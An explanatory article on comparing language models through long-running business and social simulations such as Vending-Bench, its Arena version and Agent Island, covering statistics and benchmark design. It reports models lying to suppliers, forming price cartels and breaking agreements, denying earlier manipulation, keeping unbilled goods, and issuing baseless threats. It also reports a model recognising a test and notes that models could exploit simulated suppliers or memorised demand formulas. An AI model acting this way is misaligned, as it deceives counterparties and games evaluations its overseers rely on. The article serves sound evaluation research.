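# Comparing language models through long-running simulations: design choices and what the results can show

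## How a long-running simulation differs from a fixed test

Researchers usually compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving each one the same few hundred or few thousand questions and counting the right answers. In this kind of benchmark, called a fixed test, a model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. A second method, the long-running simulation, became common during 2025 and 2026. The model works in an artificial environment, such as a shop or a small town, for simulated weeks or years, and its actions change the situations it faces later. A simulation produces one long chain of dependent steps, very often with a single number at the end, instead of the hundreds of separate scores that a fixed test produces.

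Many of these environments simulate businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models run a simulated vending machine, a job that lasts a year in the current version. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, lists related benchmarks that cover online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. Other teams have built towns of agents (models that can use tools and act repeatedly without a person approving each step) or replays of real news. The designs differ a good deal, but a few concepts describe all of them.

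### State, action, chance and log

The *state* is everything the environment remembers between one step and the next: money, stock, messages, which agents are still alive. An *action* is whatever the model does at a step, such as sending an email or changing a price. *Chance events* are the things the simulator draws at random, like the weather or the number of customers. One line then describes the whole machine:

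s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), e(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) the model's action, e(t) the chance events of that step, and f the rules of the environment. The new state becomes an input to f at the next step, a loop that a fixed test does not have.

Suppose a model runs a drinks stall, starting with $50 and 10 cans. On day 1 it orders 40 cans at $1 each for delivery on day 4, which leaves $10. Fourteen customers want a can at $2, but the stall has only ten to sell. It ends the day with $30, no stock and 40 cans still to be delivered. On day 2 the model fails to account for its first order and spends the $30 on another 30 cans. It then has no cash and nothing to sell, so it cannot pay the day's $2 rent. A grader who saw only the stock and cash on day 2 would have marked the second order as sensible.

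The model usually receives only part of s(t) and acts on that part. Language models also normally generate text with some randomness, so chance enters a run through both e(t) and a(t). Holding e(t) fixed does not remove the randomness in a(t).

A *run* is one pass through the simulation, from the starting state to the end. The *event log* records every action, message and state change in a run, so a researcher can trace the unpaid rent back to the forgotten order.

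### Why a run counts as one observation

The standard error of a fixed test score is simple to calculate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error (roughly, how far the measured score typically lands from the score on the whole pool) is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66% to 74%.

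The formula holds only if the questions are independent. In reading-comprehension tests they are not, because several questions are about the same passage and a model that misreads it will tend to miss them all. When Miller corrected for this on one such test, DROP, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. In the extreme case, where scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation.

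A run resembles a group of this kind with thousands of members. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the vending machine test, a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Using 4,000 as n in the formula would give a tiny standard error, but this would be a mistake, which statisticians call pseudoreplication, because the messages depend on one another. The stock on day 200 depends on the supplier the model found on day 3, and finding out what the balance would have been with another supplier requires a new run from the beginning. People who simulate factories and queues have long repeated whole runs for this reason. *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output Data* (Law, 2004) explains how to choose the number of complete replications, each with different random numbers.

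The individual steps of a run are good evidence about that run. A researcher can count the emails a model sent in its fourth month, or check whether it stopped restocking. But for a claim about the model, the sample size is the number of runs. Similarly, ten agents in one simulated town count as one observation because they share its history.

The same model can score very differently on two runs of the same task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the gap to path dependence, meaning that what happens early determines what is possible later. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) ran one simulated online forum 30 times, but notes that nearly all studies in its area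 report a single run, which it likens to drawing conclusions from a single case study. Fixed tests often lack statistical checks too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose, then, that a team runs a model n times and the final results have a standard deviation s. This spread is the *run-to-run variation*. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, and the 95% interval is the mean ± t × s/√n, where the multiplier t replaces 1.96 because a handful of runs gives only a rough idea of s itself. Andon Labs averages five runs per model. For five runs, which leave four degrees of freedom, the table from NIST (2015), the US standards agency, gives t = 2.78. Dividing by √5 leaves

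mean ± 1.24 standard deviations

If five runs of a model end with balances of $2,000, $5,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $9,000, the mean is $6,000, the standard deviation is about $2,740, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean is roughly $2,600 to $9,400. A rival that averaged $8,000 over its own five runs might well be no better. With five runs, the interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the mean. With three runs, that multiplier doubles to 2.48, and halving it from 1.24 takes 13 runs.

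All this assumes that results scatter in a rough bell shape, which simulated businesses often don't, because some runs end in bankruptcy while in others growth compounds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using large-sample error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points. The t multiplier corrects for the uncertainty in s, but not for a lopsided distribution. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models run a software start-up for 500 simulated days. One run of GPT-5.6 Sol finished with $11.3 million and the other two went bankrupt. If the bankruptcies count as zero, the recipe gives an interval from about minus $12 million to plus $20 million, even though the simulation stops as soon as cash drops below zero. For results like these, a plot of every run, which *CEO-BENCH* also provides, is more useful than an interval.

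### What the designs vary

Several choices made before a simulation starts affect what a comparison of models can show. The most important is whether the models interact. In *parallel worlds*, each model gets its own copy of the same environment, so a difference between copies comes from the model or from chance. In a *shared world*, different models act in one environment and affect one another, so a model's result depends partly on which other models are present. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used both designs, with four simulated towns that each had one model and a fifth that had a mixture.

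Length can mean simulated time, the number of actions, or the amount of text, and a run that is longer by one measure may not be longer by another. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so a model that used fewer messages per day got through more simulated days. Andon Labs' newer version instead sets the length at one simulated year. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, Petersson has estimated that the test runs ten to a hundred times longer than some other evaluations that also count as long.

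A score depends on both the model and its *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory. The harness matters more than in most fixed tests because a long run outgrows the model's context (the text it can take in at once), and the harness determines what drops out. Backlund and Petersson showed the model its most recent 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it databases for notes. Chen and colleagues cleared the history at the start of every simulated week and kept only the instructions and a memory file that the agent could edit. When they moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses built by the models' makers, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

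It is easy to overlook the goal a simulation gives the model. Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt that after a year it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", while Tomašević and colleagues gave their forum agents no specific aim. If a model given the first instruction gets as much money as it can out of its customers, it is at least partly obeying that instruction, and readers have to allow for this when judging the model's own tendencies.

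A simulation also needs something to play the other characters. In Backlund and Petersson's environment, another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' replies. Chen and colleagues prefer explicit formulas for almost everything, arguing that a supplier played by a language model can reward promises no real supplier would accept. In a shared world, the rival models play some of the roles. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) has no invented characters. Its agents read dated news articles as the days pass and forecast real events, which they cannot affect.

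Researchers usually control chance with a *seed*, a number that fixes the simulator's random draws so that they can be repeated. Chen and colleagues ran every model three times with seed 42. They also gave the parts of the simulator separate random-number generators, so that a decision in one area does not change the random draws in another. Repeated runs with one seed mostly show the model's own variation, and they don't show how the model would perform in a market with different luck. Akkil and colleagues instead fed their towns live weather and news, though an experimenter can switch these off.

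Builders decide separately what to score and what to log. The score can be a single number, such as a final balance, or several measures. Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators, including survivors, crimes and votes. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models play 25 old text adventure games and scored progress and harmful acts separately. With a full event log, researchers can later measure something that nobody had planned to score.

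### Validity and reproducibility

*Construct validity* concerns whether a measure captures the property it is named after. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon being measured. If a test of "long-term coherence" uses a bank balance as its score, a perfectly coherent model that haggles badly will score low, and the test's name will be misleading. *External validity* concerns whether a result holds outside the simulation, for instance whether the best manager of a simulated vending machine would also do best with a real one.

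A result is *reproducible* if another team using the same model, harness and seeds would get it again, within run-to-run variation. Reproducibility can conflict with external validity. Goel and colleagues observe that live deployments are the most realistic but are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly with a different model.

### The builders' case

Akkil and colleagues write that most evaluations of agents "look like exams": the agent does a discrete task in a clean environment and gets a score within minutes or hours. Systems in real use run for weeks or months, and the people who build simulations say some failures take that long to appear.

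Compounding error is their oldest argument. Backlund and Petersson picked a vending machine because ordering, stocking and pricing are each easy, so that failure over a long stretch would point to a lack of coherence and could not be put down to the difficulty of any one task. Some arithmetic shows the force of the idea. Imagine that a single serious slip ruins a run. A model that handles 99.9% of steps properly will get through 3,000 steps without a slip about 5% of the time, and a model at 99.99% will manage it 74% of the time. On 500 separate questions made from the same steps, the two would average half an error and a twentieth of an error, and nobody could tell them apart. (Models can repair some slips, so actual runs are more forgiving than this.)

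The second argument is that a long-running simulation can delay the consequences of a decision. In a short task, the agent gets a clear goal and quick feedback. In Chen and colleagues' simulated start-up, costs can fall due at once while the revenue or the damage to reputation arrives weeks later, and the agent has to work out which earlier decisions caused which results. *AutoVend* makes the same point about sellers, whose decisions affect inventory and cash long afterwards. Goel and colleagues study a related question, whether an agent revises its beliefs sensibly as three months of news come in.

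The remaining argument for long-running simulations is that a model's behaviour can depend on the other agents around it. Tim Davidson and colleagues at EPFL's dlab made an early version of this argument in 2024, when they had models negotiate with copies of themselves and then with different models. When different models negotiated, they seemed to copy each other's behaviour. Models that had scored poorly against their own copies did much better, while those that had scored well did worse. Akkil and colleagues likewise report that agents built on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in the single-model towns. Testing one model in isolation cannot show such an effect, and they conclude that safety assessments should examine the deployed system, including its population of agents and its feedback loops, instead of the model alone.

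## Vending-Bench: one model runs a simulated business for a year

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, built Vending-Bench to test the argument about compounding error with a job that is hard only because it is long. Newer models have far overtaken those in the first version, from February 2025. That version is still worth studying closely because its paper describes individual runs in detail and the current version calculates sales in the same way.

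### The first version, step by step

The model starts with $500, an empty vending machine and a fee of $2 a day. If it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones.

To get stock, the model uses a search engine to find popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. If the address belongs to a real company, the simulator looks up facts about that company overnight and has GPT-4o write a plausible reply. An order is an email that lists the products, quantities, delivery address and account number. The goods reach the model's storage space a few days later, and the model gets an email when they arrive.

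The model cannot physically stock the machine, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker and can fill the slots, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the model can also skip to the next day. Every morning it gets a list of what sold. It can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run of 2,000 messages took five to ten hours of real time.

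The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o makes up three numbers, which the simulator then keeps: the base sales B, a reference price P₀, and a price elasticity ε, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. If the price effect is a straight line, it comes to

sales = B × [1 + ε(P − P₀)/P₀] × calendar × weather × variety + noise

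where P is the price the model has set. The calendar factor covers the day of the week and the month. The variety factor rewards a good range of products and can cut sales by up to half if there are too many. The simulator rounds the result and caps it at the number of items available.

In a simple example, a can has base sales of 6 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, with the other factors set to 1 and the noise to zero. At $2, the machine sells 6 cans a day. At $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, it sells 6 × (1 − 0.375) = 3.75. If a can costs $1 wholesale, the machine earns $6 a day at the reference price. The most profitable price is $2.17, which raises earnings by 13 cents to $6.13 a day. If the model instead keeps the price at $2 and bargains the supplier down to 50 cents a can, earnings rise by $3 to $9 a day.

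### Mean and worst run

The score was the model's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play once, through a chat window, with the same instructions and tools.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
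| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 |

Sonnet's mean result was 2.6 times the human's, but in its worst run it sold nothing. An owner with hundreds of machines might accept that, since the good runs would make up for the bad ones, but an owner with one machine might prefer the human.

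The five Sonnet runs appear in the paper as lines on a graph, without their final values, but the published figures are enough to work out how narrow the confidence interval could possibly be. A mean of $2,218 over five runs makes a total of $11,090. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of the runs, so the other two ended at $476 and at no more than $500. The three good runs must then have averaged at least $3,371. The spread is smallest if all three ended on exactly that amount, in which case the standard deviation is about $1,580 and the 95% interval is

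$2,218 ± 1.24 × $1,580, or about $260 to $4,180

The actual interval can only be wider, and even this one contains the mean of every other player in the table, including the human. Sonnet's clear lead in the ranking could therefore owe quite a lot to luck, although its three good runs show that it could sometimes make much more than the human did.

A model's worst run is also a flawed measure. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Sonnet tie for the highest score on it, but four of Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale. Flash kept its money because it failed early. The clock moves only when a model uses a tool or ends the day, so a model that stops using its tools also stops paying the fee. o3-mini made money in four of its five runs, but its worst run still scored lower than Flash's.

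The minimum also depends on the number of runs. If a model breaks down in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one breakdown in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that breaks down 20% of the time, this is 20% with one run and 67% with five. The human had only one run, and so far less opportunity to fail than the models. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge this, and add that the player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the task. That may well be right, but a single run can't confirm it. Even after five good runs out of five, a model's true breakdown rate could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

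The human's score is also limited because the session ended after five hours, on day 67, while the machine was still making sales. o3-mini's longest run reached day 222. The Gemini 2.0 Pro row may come from a single run, since its mean and minimum are identical to the cent, which five varying runs would not produce.

### Breakdowns that began with a delivery date

Most of the failures in the first version started the same way. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the model assumed the goods were in storage and told the sub-agent to load them. Sometimes the delivery didn't come until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models often tried other things instead.

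In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. From then on it answered every prompt to continue by insisting that the business was dead. One of its messages lists remaining funds of $476, which matches its lowest score. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, spent hundreds of messages on despairing remarks and stories about itself, and eventually noticed that the arrival email had a later timestamp than its attempt to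 restock.

These cases support the idea that a small slip can ruin a long run. They are less clear evidence about coherence in general, because so many came from the same ambiguity in one kind of email. A clearer confirmation email might have raised most of the scores in the table.

Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the breakdowns happened because the context filled up. After some weeks, a run's history outgrows the model's 30,000-token context. For nine models, they compared the average day the context filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length could not be the whole explanation. Sonnet, for example, kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled.

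However, the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its context until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation between when they stopped selling and when they filled their contexts is 0.81. This doesn't prove that full contexts caused the breakdowns, because a model that writes little each day will tend to do both later, whatever makes it fail. A more informative experiment in the same paper ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, five times each. The model did worse with more history, but its performance also declined over time with only 10,000 tokens. So a larger context did not solve the problem, at least for one small model, and long inputs may have contributed to it.

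### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. It keeps the $500 starting balance, the $2 daily fee and the emailed orders. The additions are largely based on problems the company had with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they advertised, deliveries arrive late or fail, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model also has better tools for notes and reminders.

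The score is now the bank balance after a year, so unsold stock counts for nothing. This matters more than it may seem to. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini in the first version, seven increased the model's net worth but only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and that was not the run with the highest net worth. By the new rule, nine of the ten would have made no profit. (Models that knew the rule would presumably have sold off their stock, which is why the new prompt states it.)

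Readers can switch the leaderboard from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of a model's five balances. A bad run lowers the geometric mean much more than the ordinary mean. For Sonnet's five runs in 2025, the ordinary mean was $2,218 and the geometric mean was at most about $1,560.

In this version, according to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. If the leading models all stay coherent for the whole year, then coherence no longer separates them, and a good part of the remaining difference is skill at buying. That skill is useful to measure, but the test was designed to measure coherence, and the final balance doesn't show how much each contributed. As *AutoVend* points out, end results alone reveal little about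 why an agent succeeded or failed, and other benchmarks have started to trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### The $63,000 estimate and the loopholes

A bank balance has no natural maximum, so it is hard to tell how good a score of $10,000 is. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. The estimate is based on the most profitable product that models found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumes that a good player could get suppliers down to half price and work out the best way to fill the machine from 60 days of sales data. The business would then make $206 a day for 302 days, for a total of $62,212.

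To reach the daily figure at a profit of $4 an item, the machine would have to sell more than 50 items a day, while Sonnet in the first version sold about 15 a day until its sales stopped. The estimate also depends heavily on the discount. Suppose a bag sells for $6 and the supplier asks $4. Buying at half price raises the profit per bag from $2 to $4, so without the discount the same sales would bring in only about $31,000. The estimate also leaves out the cost of late deliveries, failed suppliers and refunds. Andon Labs considers its assumptions conservative, since its real machines have sold far more expensive things than crisps. But the estimate is a calculation, and no player has shown that the strategy works for a whole simulated year.

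Andon Labs describes ways to make much more than this, so it isn't a ceiling either. The suppliers are language models, and a clever enough customer could talk them into giving goods away. Nothing prevents a model from stocking items worth far more than a vending machine normally holds. A model can also exploit the sales equations. If demand is a straight line, the average sales at two prices are enough to draw it. For example, selling 6 cans at $2 and 3.75 at $2.50 means that each extra dollar reduces sales by 4.5 cans, and the best price follows from simple algebra. A good analyst would work this out from noisy data in a real shop, but a model that remembers it from the published paper is closer to a student who has already seen the exam.

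The simulated suppliers' openness to persuasion is already affecting runs, though nobody has reported a model that got everything free. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an email in which Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged discounted prices, when the current supplier had not agreed to the discount. The new supplier matched those prices. A human wholesaler might have asked for an invoice, and a simulator with fixed rules would have no supplier to persuade. However, a model can score high without lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied and made $15,515, while Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and made $9,235.

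### Scores in late 2026

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November 15 post by a Chinese AI news outlet, relays the newest standings from Andon Labs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with $16,484, about 26% of the $63,000 estimate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth. The table combines these results with scores that Andon Labs published in September, and leaves out some models ranked above Fable 5.2.

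| Model | Average final balance | Published ± |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |

The leaderboard doesn't define its ± values, so it is unclear how much of this ranking reflects real differences between the models. The error bars on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs, are standard errors. If these are too, the 95% interval for Opus 5 is $11,182 ± 2.78 × $2,094, or roughly $5,400 to $17,000, and every model in the table falls inside it. If they are standard deviations of the five runs, the interval is about $8,600 to $13,800, and the top three models are clearly ahead. Opus 5 and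 Opus 4.7 are too close to separate in either case. More runs would help, but they are expensive. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in usage fees, according to Andon Labs, so five runs cost about $4,000. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 a run, and the company ran it six times.

Andon Labs also fits a straight line through the record-setting models and finds that the record rises by $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Records can only go up, so a close fit is less impressive than it would be for all models. Newer models from the same company don't always score higher. Opus 5.5 finished $1,947 below Opus 5, although that gap is smaller than the ± on Opus 5's score alone.

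Fable 5.2's result raises a different problem, *simulation awareness*, which is a model's recognition that its surroundings are simulated or a test. According to 新智元, the model suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. It recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the published description of Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers that cheat and close and customers who demand refunds. The model still did poorly, despite knowing how the simulation modelled sales. Andon Labs attributes this partly to its caution, because it placed only small orders and so could not get wholesale prices. It also negotiated weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track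 of its business.

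## Vending-Bench Arena and Agent Island: rival models in one world

In Vending-Bench 2, each model has a market to itself. In Vending-Bench Arena, also by Andon Labs, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each has its own bank account and score. The models can email one another, and some have sold stock to their rivals.

The Arena is a shared world, so the next state depends on what every model does. With three models, the equation for the state becomes

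s(t+1) = f(s(t), a₁(t), a₂(t), a₃(t), e(t))

If one owner cuts the price of water, another may sell less water the next day without having changed anything. The Arena also allows price wars, cartels and broken promises between competitors, which cannot occur when a model is alone in its market.

### Line-ups and results in 2026

The table lists the main line-ups and the number of games (complete Arena runs) behind each result. "At least 1" means the evidence is only a description of particular episodes or a result reported without details.

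| Line-up | Result | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, a ChatGPT model and others | Opus 4.6 arranged a fixed price for water | at least 1 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 did better, without deception | at least 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 and rivals | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion | at least 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 11, 2 and 1 broken agreements | at most 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol won three games; no cartels | 4 |

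Opus 4.6 agreed with one rival to sell bottled water at $3, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. When the ChatGPT-run machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. Futurism adds that the model steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. These episodes don't show how often the model would do the same things over many games.

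A one-line summary by Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7. If the summary is right, a model can win in the Arena without cheating. OpenAI's models don't all play honestly, though. GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, won most of its games, and Andon Labs says it is the first GPT model they have seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

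The line-up with Opus 5 produced the most elaborate dealings. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models wrote to one another under pseudonyms, and that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. The counts of broken agreements come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

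Andon Labs wrote in September that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, so the 14 broken agreements come from six games at most. It also matters how many agreements each model made. If Opus 5 made 40 and broke 11, while Kimi K3 made two and broke one, then Kimi K3 was the less reliable partner. (Vending Times gives Opus 5's winning average as $11,182, but that is its average on the single-player leaderboard, so it is probably not an Arena result.)

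In the four September games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four, but if the three models were equally good, any particular one would win at least three games 11% of the time, and there would be such a winner in a third of all four-game series. Stronger evidence for GPT-6 Sol is its average lead of about $2,400 over Opus 5.5, and its earlier single-player runs, in which it beat both other models by nearly $4,000 or more.

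The best-supported difference in behaviour is between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times over its four games and decided against it each time. If the two models were equally prone to collude, and six of the ten games had a cartel, the chance that all six would be Opus 5's is 1 in 210. However, the two models faced different rivals. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either, so Opus 5.5 may have had fewer invitations to collude.

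### Why a score belongs to the line-up as well as the model

Suppose 60 people a day at one location want a drink, 50 want a snack, and every sale earns $1. Model A sells only drinks and model B sells only snacks. If a third model, C, sells drinks and takes half of that trade, A earns $30 a day and B earns $50. If C is replaced by D, which sells snacks and takes half of the snack trade, A earns $60 and B earns $25. The ranking of A and B reverses even though neither model changed its behavior.

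Agreements can have the same effect. A model that keeps its agreements may do well when its rivals do too, but badly when one of them secretly undercuts it. Kimi K3's bad week resulted as much from Opus 5's conduct as from its own, and the same policy might have worked against another rival.

The September results seem to show a reversal of this kind. Grok 4.7 made $1,302 more than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but $164 less when they competed. With only four games, a $164 gap is too small to show which is better in the Arena, and the reversal may well be chance. The drops from the models' single-player average earnings are more striking, at 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and only 12% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 may cope better with competition, or it may have had less to lose, since it earned the least of the three when running alone. Testing another line-up could help decide between these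 explanations.

Playing more games with the same three models would only measure more precisely how each does against the other two. To learn how a model does in general, researchers have to vary its opponents, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten models can form 120 groups of three. If models use as much text in the Arena as they do alone, a game between GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol would cost about $1,390 in usage fees. At that price, one game for each of the 120 groups would cost about $167,000.

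The three balances from one game also depend on each other, since a sale at one machine can be a lost sale at another. Treating them as three independent observations would be the same mistake as treating each message in a run as an independent observation.

### Agent Island: many games and a rating

A shared world that is cheaper to run makes it possible to play hundreds of games with changing opponents. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games among 49 models, based on the reality television show *Survivor*. For each game, the software draws seven different models at random and gives them anonymous labels.

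Each of the five elimination rounds has the same steps:

1. Every player picks another for a private conversation.
2. Every player makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
3. The players vote in private, and the one with the most votes leaves. The software breaks ties at random.
4. All players, including those already out, update their memory of the game.

After five rounds, the two remaining players each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to eliminate rivals and still win enough of their votes at the end. Actions have delayed consequences, as in a long simulation, but the game is much shorter. One complete sample log has 251 events, while a year of Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages.

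To turn the results into a ranking, Murphy uses a Plackett–Luce model. It gives each model i a positive number λᵢ, its skill, and assumes that

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of λ over all players in the game)

The three highest-rated models are GPT-5.5 with a skill of 5.64, GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86. In a game between just these three, the skills would total 11.60. GPT-5.5 would win with probability 5.64/11.60, or 48.6%, GPT-5.2 with 26.7% and GPT-5.3 Codex with 24.7%. If a model with a skill of 1 replaced GPT-5.3 Codex, the total would fall to 9.74, and the chances of winning would be 57.9% for GPT-5.5, 31.8% for GPT-5.2 and 10.3% for the new model. In both games, GPT-5.5 is 1.82 times as likely to win as GPT-5.2.

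Only these ratios are meaningful, because doubling every λ would leave all the predictions unchanged. A skill of 5.64 therefore describes a model's standing only within this pool of players.

The method is Bayesian, which means that it begins with a provisional belief about each skill and revises it as results come in. Here the provisional belief is a gamma distribution with an average of 1. After the games, the estimate is roughly

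λᵢ ≈ (1 + wins) / (1 + sum over i's games of 1/T)

where T is the total skill of the players in a game. Consider a model that has won 10 games out of 50. If T was 10 in every game, its estimate is 11/(1 + 5) = 1.83. If it had the same record in stronger company, with T at 20, the estimate would be 11/(1 + 2.5) = 3.14. This is how the rating adjusts for opponents, which an average balance in the Arena does not do. Since T depends on the skills that the method is trying to find, a computer estimates all of them together by repeated random sampling. It returns a range of plausible values for each model as well as an average.

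GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas seven equal players would each win 14%. The 95% range for its skill is 3.73 to 7.97, and the range for GPT-5.2 is 2.07 to 4.57. Although the ranges overlap, the probability that GPT-5.5 is stronger is 99.8%, because GPT-5.5's true skill is very unlikely to be near the bottom of its range while GPT-5.2's is near the top. The probability that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex are ranked in the right order is only 66%, even after 249 games each. An Arena with four games per line-up is therefore unlikely to separate models that close in skill.

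### What a single rating hides

Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds between two players stay the same whoever else is in the game. The market for drinks and snacks breaks this assumption. If half of the games included C and half included D, A and B would each win half of them. They would get equal ratings, and the formula would give them even odds in every game, even though which of them wins depends entirely on whether the third player is C or D.

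Murphy found evidence that voters in Agent Island favour models from their own company. When the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist made by their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The advantage was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but the estimates for Anthropic, Google and xAI were too uncertain to rule out zero. The players have anonymous labels, so a voter may be recognising a familiar style, or it may find arguments like its own more convincing.

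A bias of this size can change results. Suppose a final has five voters, each equally likely to choose either finalist. If one finalist and two of the voters are OpenAI models, and each of those voters leans towards that finalist by 15.7 points, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%, assuming the votes are independent. The three top-rated models are all OpenAI's, and some of their lead may come from this bias. Murphy acknowledges that the finding calls into question the scoring method, which gives each model one skill regardless of its opponents.

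The ranking can also make thin evidence look solid. The model in 20th place out of 49 had played one game and lost it. Its estimate of 0.89 is hardly more than the starting value of 1, and its 95% range runs from 0.02 to 3.35, but it stands above models with more than 250 games. (Murphy removed some models from the pool along the way because of weak play, unreliable service or cost, which is one reason why the numbers of games differ so much.)

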